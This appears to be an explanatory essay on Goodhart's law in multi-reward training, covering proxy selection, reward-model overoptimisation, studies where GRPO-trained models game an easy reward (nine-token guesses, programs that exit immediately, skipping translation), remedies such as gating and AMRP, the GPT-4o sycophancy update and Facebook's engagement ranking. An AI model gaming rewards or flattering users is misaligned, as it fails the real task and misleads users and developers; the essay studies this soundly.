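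El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user who gets attached to whatever he has already seen. The measure underestimated how easily he gets attached. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure that is good on average can be very bad at identifying the best candidate.

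#### When the error depends on the goal

Errors often do depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that they don't. When the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more, selecting harder keeps raising the goal even if the two are correlated. Among options that measure above a high threshold m, the goal averages about

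m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the goal averages 0.67m when the two are unrelated, 0.62m when c is 0.3 and 0.78m when c is −0.3. Meanwhile, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options drops towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* case, since the measure looks less and less informative but still leads to better options.

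In their other example, the error has a thick tail and tends to be largest when the goal is close to its minimum of zero, so stricter selection drives the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what the simpler results suggest. With one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the goal to a quarter, and with a thinner tail it cuts the goal to a sixteenth. So a breeder needs to know which options have the large errors, as well as how thick the error's tail is.

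Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the use of several proxies to future work, but some results follow from the properties of power laws. If a breeder averages five proxies for one goal, and their errors are independent and follow the power law above, a very large error becomes about 11 times rarer. The tail keeps its shape, so averaging only postpones the problem. When proxies for different goals are added together, the tail of the total error is as thick as the thickest tail among the individual errors, so one proxy with a thick-tailed error is enough to spoil selection on the sum.

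### Combining reward models

Reward models are proxies for human judgement, and developers optimise heavily against them. Training nearly always raises the reward model's score, but beyond some point people may like the answers less. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The experimenters trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, then measured the gold score as they optimised a policy against a proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that overoptimisation persisted in this set-up, though larger proxies and more data reduced it.

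*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its gold-model set-up leaves out the gap between what human judges choose and what they really want. It also says the results may not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied combinations of reward models and looked for each model's *proxy point*, the score beyond which further increases make the answers worse on a separate evaluation. They reported that these points depend on how the reward models are correlated.

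A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a policy's true value is the sum of two rewards minus a tenth of the squared distance that training has moved it from its starting point. Each unit of distance along one reward's own best direction raises that reward by 1 and the other by r, the correlation between them. True value is highest when each reward being trained on has risen by 5(1 + r), whether the developer trains on one reward or on both equally. That rise is 7.5 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0, and 2.5 when r is −0.5. A developer who kept stopping at 7.5 after r had fallen from 0.5 to 0 would overshoot the best stopping point by 50%.

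Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training each reward only up to its proxy point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this method as a constrained problem, in which the policy stays close to the original model while the rewards reach their targets. The algorithm adjusts each reward's weight during training, much as the video-reasoning method did to reach its target length.

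That paper also tried the method with a single reward model. To find the proxy point, the researchers trained policies to maximise the reward with nothing keeping them close to the original model, and plotted the results against a gold model. They repeated this several times and used the most conservative point. The drawback is that a developer needs a trustworthy evaluation to find the points, and has to overoptimise a few policies first.

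*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more pessimistic approach, training the policy to do well under the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. The correlation is calculated over the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before training. No such correlation can rule out an arbitrarily low true reward for outputs that the reference policy never produces, and training may find those outputs. The developer also has to choose the required correlation.

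The paper compares its method with the average of five reward models trained from the same pretrained model on the same data, with only their random seeds differing. Such models probably share many of their mistakes. Averaging five models with unrelated errors would leave 20% of the error variance, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it would leave 0.8 + 0.2/5, or 84%. Agreement among the five may therefore be little more reliable than one model's score.

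### Links that hold at the extremes

Cities with the most hairdressers also have the most dentists. The link holds even among the largest cities, because both numbers depend on population, which varies far more between cities than the number of hairdressers or dentists per person. Someone who picked the city with the most hairdressers would almost certainly get one with many dentists.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results include the case where the goal has a thicker tail than the error. An extreme value of the measure then nearly always results from an extreme value of the goal, and the correlation among the top options approaches 1. A common cause can also protect a link without thick tails, by making it strong to begin with. In the herd example, two scores with a correlation of 0.9 still had a correlation of 0.53 among the top 10%.

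A link between two metrics that share a common cause can survive selection and still fail when somebody intervenes. Larger towns have more hairdressers and more dentists, but if a government paid a bonus for every new hairdresser, towns would gain hairdressers without gaining dentists. Breeding is mostly selection, so a common cause such as a cow's general health can keep two traits linked for many generations. Training a neural network creates outputs that didn't exist before, so the link is reliable only if the easiest way to raise the measure is through the common cause.

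The correlation among top scorers isn't a good test of whether a proxy still works, because in the benign case it falls towards zero while the goal keeps improving. Comparing averages works better. The breeder could compare the average lifetime milk of cows in the top 1% for first-year milk with that of the next 9%. If the top 1% give no more, stricter selection on first-year milk is useless, and if they give less, it is harmful. She would have to wait years for the result, but a developer can get one within days by asking people to judge answers from several levels of reward.

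## How can a sum of sound rewards defeat the main goal?

Training on the sum of two rewards can produce a model that collects the easy reward and neglects the hard one, even if both rewards measure exactly what they should. Unlike the failing proxies in the previous examples, a check for correct answers and a count of tokens may contain no errors for an optimiser to exploit, yet a model trained on both may learn to give short wrong answers. Two groups of researchers described this failure in 2026, one calling it *multi-reward hacking* and the other *aggregation-induced reward hacking*.

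### How GRPO compares answers

Both groups worked mainly with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It works like the earlier method for training on correctness and brevity: the model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight or 16, and those with above-average rewards become more probable while the rest become less probable. GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

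A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

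Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If a correct answer earned 100 instead of 1, the advantages in this group would be the same.

### The easy reward and the hard one

Now suppose a short answer also earns 1 point. A short wrong answer and a long correct one then earn the same total, but the model can always keep its answer short, while it solves the problem only some of the time. Giving a short guess is therefore the more reliable way to earn a point.

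In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically with three possible actions. One action earns nothing. The easy action always earns the extra reward, and it also earns the main reward with probability η, which they call the *compatibility* of the rewards. The main-task action also earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, the success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

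With a success rate of 0.9 and a compatibility of 0.1, the main-task action succeeds at the main task with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The last column of the table assumes the developer really values the main task at 0.9 and the extra goal at 0.1.

| Action | Chance of main reward | Chance of extra reward | Sum of rewards | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
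| Main task | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The sum ranks the easy action first, although its true value is less than a quarter of the other's. The gap between the two sums is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is 0.09 here. It shrinks as the model improves, but disappears only if the model never fails or the rewards always occur together. With a success rate of 0.99, the easy action still leads by 0.009.

Li and colleagues calculated what GRPO does from a starting policy that picks the main-task action 45% of the time, the easy action 5% of the time and the useless action 50% of the time. At first, the main-task action becomes more common, because the policy already tries it often and it usually beats the useless action. Once the useless action is rare, the other two mostly compete with each other, and the easy one becomes more common. It reaches a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates. A developer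 who measured true value during training would see it rise and later fall to 0.19.

The paper's Theorem 1 extends the result to any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the score when an answer earns another reward, and gives a higher score for one reward than for none. Under any such rule, if ρ and η are both below 1, the probability of the easy action tends to 1 for any group of at least two answers, any positive step size and any starting policy that gives each action a nonzero probability.

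The proof replaces each random update with its average and covers only a single prompt with three possible actions. It also doesn't establish how fast the easy action comes to dominate. With a success rate of 0.5 and a compatibility of 0.8, this took a million updates from one starting point, far longer than most training runs. The theorem does show that a model isn't safe just because it starts out mostly doing the main task.

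Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the developer wants. Under a true reward that is itself a weighted sum, the main-task action is better only if ρ times the main task's weight exceeds the extra goal's weight. Somebody who cared about brevity exactly as much as correctness would have no reason to complain about the easy action. The developer in the example cares nine times as much about the main task and has trained on a sum that weights them equally. (This differs from an inward-curving Pareto front, where no weights select the option she wants. Here, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 rank the actions correctly.)

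### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained real models on hard maths problems. The main reward was for a correct final answer. In one set of runs, they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. In another, they added a reward for negative final answers, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows *pass@4*, conventionally the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

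| Training | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

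Qwen3-4B scored 0.220 when rewarded equally for correctness and brevity, compared with 0.634 in a separate run rewarded for correctness alone. With the brevity reward, its answers averaged nine tokens, enough for a boxed number but no working. It succeeded 20.7% of the time with one attempt and 22.0% with four, so it was giving nearly the same guess on every try.

The collapsed model averaged a total reward of 1.21, because all its answers were short enough and 20.7% were correct. The model trained on correctness alone would have averaged 0.70, because only 20% of its answers were short enough.

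The same thing happened with programming. The main reward required a program to pass every test, and the extra reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.459 before training. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593, but training on both rewards with equal weights lowered it to 0.350. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the model learned to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108.

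These experiments aren't equally good evidence about sound rewards. The brevity and 60-millisecond tests are more direct evidence, because a developer might reasonably want short answers and fast programs. They are fairly harsh tests, though, since a model trained on correctness alone used 310 tokens on average and the brevity reward stopped at 200. Li and colleagues built the other two rewards, for negative answers and for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, to imitate loopholes in grading. Nobody wants negative answers for their own sake, and a program can finish that quickly only by failing. Those results show that adding a correctness reward doesn't neutralise a bad reward.

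The models were also small or mid-sized, with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The brevity reward still harmed the larger models, but it harmed the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less. That model, which had a longer limit of 512 tokens for a short answer, got 57.9% of problems right when trained with equal weights and 70.8% when trained on correctness alone. During training, it alternated between guessing without any working and working through problems properly.

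### Why a small weight doesn't always help

In the three-action model, giving the extra reward its true weight of 0.1 solves the problem for an algorithm that follows the average reward exactly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this fix.

Suppose that none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are short. The short answers earn 0.1 each and the others earn 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer in the first example. The advantage would still be 1.73 with a weight of 0.001. If one of the other six answers had been correct and earned 0.9, its advantage would have been 2.62, and each short wrong answer would have had an advantage of −0.13.

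Giving the reward for an easy action a small weight protects the main goal only in groups that contain at least one correct answer. Li and colleagues calculated that, on hard enough problems, GRPO can favour the easy action even when its reward has a thousandth of the main reward's weight.

This probably explains the odd result in the table, where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer reward but didn't protect Qwen3-1.7B. Before training, the larger model solved 4.8% of problems per attempt and the smaller one solved 6.8%. If all problems were equally hard, about 67% of the larger model's groups of eight and 57% of the smaller model's would have contained no correct answer. But the larger model learned more from training. Trained on correctness alone, it eventually solved 50% of problems per attempt, which would leave only 0.4% of groups without a correct answer.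 The smaller model reached 31%, which would leave 5%. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to have got past the period when many groups had no correct answer before negative answers took over, while Qwen3-1.7B didn't.

Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but results from a second method, *Rubric Dropout*, support it. This method ignores the extra reward in a random half of the groups. Under the negative-answer reward, it too prevented collapse in the larger model but not the smaller one. The larger model might still have collapsed with more training. On Qwen3-1.7B, smaller weights only delayed the collapse. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with equal weights on the negative-answer reward, matched the correctness-only run for most of its training and then fell to 4.4% accuracy.

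The same weights failed on both Qwen models when the extra reward was for brevity. A likely reason is that the untrained models were right less often than a good guess would be. At first, Qwen3-4B used nearly all of its 512 tokens and was right about 5% of the time, while the collapsed model's guesses were right about 20% of the time. Moving towards quick guesses could therefore have raised both rewards early on, so more weight on correctness wouldn't have discouraged it. Guessing a negative number offers no such benefit, because few of the answers are negative.

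### Getting stuck

In the three-action model, the easy action has the highest total, but a trained model can also settle on a shortcut that doesn't have the highest total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards for accuracy, the required format and staying within a length limit. A correct answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 3, and a wrong answer that meets them earns 2.

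Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total rose because the format and length rewards together went from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. The model had switched to short, well-formatted, wrong answers, and a developer who watched only the total would have thought training was going well.

Once most answers are short, correctly formatted and wrong, GRPO can push the model away from correct ones. Suppose seven of eight answers are like this and earn 2 each. The eighth is correct but earns only 1, because it runs over the length limit and is cut off before it completes the required format. Its advantage is −2.65, while each wrong answer's is +0.38, so training on this group makes the only correct answer less likely. If all eight answers are short, correctly formatted and wrong, the advantages are zero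 and nothing changes.

By this stage, it may be too late to remove the extra reward. Li and colleagues tried a version of Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method, which lowers the weight of a reward that has passed its target. Once at least half the answers were short, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. Qwen3-4B still finished with a pass@4 of 0.222 and nine-token answers. It gave almost the same guess every time, so most groups probably contained no better answer for training to reinforce.

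The outcome can depend on which behaviour a model happens to find first. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models with equal weights on correctness and brevity, this time with a limit of 128 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model learned to fit its reasoning within the limit and got more than half the problems right, while the 3-billion-parameter model learned to guess and got fewer than 30% right. Reasoning within the limit earns a higher summed reward than guessing, so the smaller model did poorly even on the summed reward.

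### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) changes how GRPO combines rewards, because a reward with a wide spread can dominate the sum. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.1. GRPO's advantage then has a correlation of only 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, so both correlations become 0.71. With K unrelated rewards, each correlation is 1/√K. Similarly, a breeder who selects for K unrelated traits makes 1/√K as much progress on each as she would by selecting for that trait alone.

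Experiments on translation from English into Chinese and Japanese used one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO earned high readability scores by not translating. In the Japanese task, it sometimes wrote a simplified English sentence instead. In the Chinese task, 69% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% after training with MO-GRPO.

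Adding a penalty for output in the wrong language was a simpler repair and worked almost as well. With the penalty, the rate of wrong-language output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. Another language model, acting as judge, then preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from a readability score that didn't account for language. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that weighting goals equally after normalisation can be a problem when one goal matters more than another.

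*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but does so because GRPO can give an answer the same advantage whether it satisfies one goal or both. If one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the second answer earns both rewards, for a total of 2, the advantages are the same. GDPO doubles them in the second case, to −1.41 and +1.41, so satisfying both goals counts for more. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, to stop them growing as developers add rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO for a model that works with a search engine.

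Liu and colleagues report that GDPO generally did better than GRPO. When they tested how well a small model calls external software tools, accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. But with both methods, a model trained for correctness and length learned to satisfy the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO.

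Separate normalisation did much worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, where MO-GRPO collapsed about as badly as the plain sum under both extra rewards for maths. The group with one correct answer and seven short, tidy, wrong ones shows why normalising doesn't help. The correct answer gets +2.65 for accuracy, −2.65 for format and −2.65 for length, for a total of −2.65, the same as under GRPO. If no answer in a group is correct, accuracy contributes nothing to the total, however the algorithm scales it.

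Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantages depend on which reward an answer earned as well as on the total. In the three-action model, MO-GRPO still ended up with the easy action at a compatibility of 0.1. At 0.2, it kept the main-task action when it started from one policy but lost it when it started from another. So MO-GRPO offers some protection when one answer can often satisfy both goals.

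Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO. I expect it to have similar weaknesses, because its extra rescaling applies to the whole batch and leaves the relative sizes of the advantages almost unchanged. But Yuan and colleagues found that GDPO helped in their maths setting. With fixed weights, its average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO and 55.9% for the untrained model, so it prevented most of the loss.

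Each team found that its own method beat its rivals', so tests by rivals are especially useful. A weak starting model can't be the whole reason for Li and colleagues' worse results, because their two Llama models solved about half of the maths problems before training. After training with MO-GRPO and the negative-answer reward, they solved 8% and 6%. The rewards may have conflicted more in Li and colleagues' tests. Their brevity tests of MO-GRPO set a limit of 200 tokens or fewer, whereas Liu and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1-7B use 4,000 tokens before it lost the length reward.

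### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, *trust-anchored gating*, gives the extra reward only when the main task succeeds. With their usual setting, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0. In the three-action model, the average reward is now 0.10 for the easy action and 0.505 for the main-task action. They prove that GRPO then settles on the main-task action from any starting policy, provided the model can sometimes succeed at the main task.

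It matters that a correct long answer still earns some reward. In another experiment, only answers that were both correct and short earned a reward, and Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell to 0.219.

With gating, Qwen3-4B gave answers 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about 5 percentage points lower, at 0.581. The two Llama models lost more accuracy. They got 66% and 63% of problems right per attempt with gating, compared with 77% without any reward for brevity.

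The gate allows this kind of loss because shorter answers can make up for lower accuracy in the average reward, as they could in the earlier scheme that always ranked correct answers above wrong ones. With the gate, being right 60% of the time with short answers earns 0.6 on average, more than the 0.45 for being right 90% of the time with long ones. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the main-task action produces answers that are both correct and short as often as the easy action does. A developer can raise the relative reward for long correct answers, although this made no clear difference to accuracy in tests on Qwen3-1.7B.

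Gating also has the side effect of making the model brief even when it is wrong. In the Qwen3-1.7B run, 39% of all answers were short and wrong, though such answers received no reward. About 54% of wrong answers were short, compared with 58% of correct ones, evidently because the model couldn't predict which answers would be right.

Liu and colleagues had already tested a length reward that only correct answers could earn, an approach they credit to earlier work. With GDPO, it raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's score, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This reward also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable.

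Besides the proof, Li and colleagues add a way to choose the main reward automatically. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and select the reward that changes the model's behaviour least, because they expect that shortcuts tend to produce outputs the original model would almost never write. This method selected correctness in every test, but it requires an extra training run for each reward. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a reward matches what people want. A reward for something the model already does would barely change it. A developer who knows that correctness comes first can skip this step, but gating gives her no way to treat several goals as equally important.

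### Shifting weight to the reward that lags

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need a main goal. *Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection* (AMRP) changes each reward's weight during training, based on three factors. The weight goes up if the reward's average is below that of the others, if the reward varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three factors and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

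Suppose 25% of answers are accurate, 95% have the right format and 95% are short enough, and these rates are steady. With the paper's default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the other two get about 0.14 each. In the earlier group of eight, the correct answer now gets a reward of 2.73 and each wrong one gets 0.27, so the correct answer's advantage changes from −2.65 to +2.65.

The table shows averages over three sets of maths problems for Qwen3-4B, in per cent.

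| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model less accurate, while training with AMRP made it more accurate. But AMRP did worse on format and length, mostly because the model needed long reasoning on hard problems and ran out of tokens before closing the required tags. Fixed weights did better on the average of the three measures, so AMRP's result is an improvement only for someone who cares more about accuracy than the other two, as most people setting maths problems presumably do.

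The benefit of AMRP varied a lot between experiments. DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 15.9% accuracy with fixed weights and 18.6% with AMRP, and its format score barely changed. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP raised the average score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

AMRP gives more weight to whichever reward lags, so it can favour the wrong one. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave a correct answer about 5% of the time and a negative answer 0.5% of the time. If a developer used AMRP with the negative-answer reward, it would at first give negative answers about three times the weight of correct ones. The weights would shift back as negative answers became common, but by then the model might already be stuck giving them. The developer could build in a lasting preference for accuracy, an option that Yuan and colleagues tested with their format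 and length rewards. Accuracy was 60.2%, no better than with AMRP alone, but nobody has tested this option against a reward that deserves no weight.

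## What happened when deployed systems optimised several signals?

Researchers who suspect that a second reward has made a model worse can train another copy without that reward and compare the two. OpenAI and Facebook each changed several signals at once in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. In both cases there is good evidence that something got worse, but much less evidence about which change was responsible.

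### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

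OpenAI then published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, put more of the blame on a combination of changes.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to a model separately and then combines them into one update. This update changed how the model used user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. The company was already training its models on a weighted set of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers.

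OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

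#### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of the launch checks tested for it. The company decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

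The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same measure as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, rewarding thumbs-ups will teach the model to flatter, and a trial that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers didn't rely on ratings, so their unease deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

#### Was it the combination?

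A made-up example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.4. With any one of these changes, the frank answer still wins by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The ranking reverses because the three effects add up to more than 1 point, even though each is no larger than it would be alone.

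The ratings alone could also have caused all the damage. If they favoured flattery by 1.2 points and the other two changes had no effect, the combined model would behave exactly the same. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could retrain the model three times, leaving out a different change each time. If all three changes were needed to cause the problem, removing any one would make the frank answer score highest again, but if the ratings alone caused it, only removing them would help.

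OpenAI's two accounts don't report a test like this or give a figure for how much sycophancy rose. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that is weak evidence that each was harmless, because a test that doesn't measure sycophancy can't detect a small increase in it. The experiment in which friendlier training examples made models more sycophantic also suggests that one change alone might have caused the rise.

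We can therefore be fairly confident that the update as a whole caused the problem, since OpenAI compared the new version with the old one and withdrew it. The thumbs-up reward plausibly played a role, and the combination may have too, though that inference is more tentative.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, let volunteers try some models early and give more weight to expert testers. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even if users liked the model. This makes good behaviour a requirement for launch, so high ratings can't make up for flattery.

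The company also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of or come to regret, but it would help less when users keep enjoying a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see first, would give priority to posts that started conversations between people. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said such conversations would be better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less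 time on the site. Citing internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement.

Facebook's new measure, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), was a weighted sum. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the weights for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
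|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five or so different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

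Employees chose these weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting. For instance, many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare still counted for at least as much as five likes.

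The points didn't depend on whether an interaction was friendly. Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A baby photo that gets 40 likes and two long comments from friends then earns 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 points, while a political post on which strangers write 12 long comments insulting each other earns 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108.

The change worked on most of the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. It worked less well in some places. In India it reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a more balanced mix of MSI and video.

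#### Anger and reshares

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best on its platform. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

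Peretti had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic since the change, but Facebook's own researchers found something similar. A memo from that November reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and websites. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

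The change may also have affected what people wrote. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Such adaptation, an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, would make the harm hard to detect in a test that changes the ranking for only a few users, because politicians write the same posts for everyone.

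#### Changing the weights

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced the weight of the "angry" emoji through the leaked documents.

| Period | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight of the angry reaction that year, but managers were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another.

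After the change in September 2020, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, which means Facebook hadn't reached the Pareto front.

It's less clear that the angry emoji was responsible. Facebook raised the weight of "love" and "sad" at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Before the adjustment for relationships, they would have earned about 2.1 billion points a week at five points each, against 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from "love". Angry reactions could still have made a big difference to the few posts that attracted most of them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That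 For You* criticises Merrill and Oremus for stressing anger when all five new emoji had started with the same weight.

Reshares provide better evidence about cause. One part of the formula, which employees called *downstream MSI*, raised a post's rank if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In tests, giving this part less weight for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. An employee, Anna Stepanov, then proposed extending it. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was created to measure whether people's interactions were meaningful, but by then the company was using it to decide whether to make changes that reduced misinformation.

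#### Scores without a ceiling

Facebook also demoted bad posts to limit harm, typically by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, which still puts the post at the top of the feed. Removing such posts, or capping their scores before halving them, would have avoided this.

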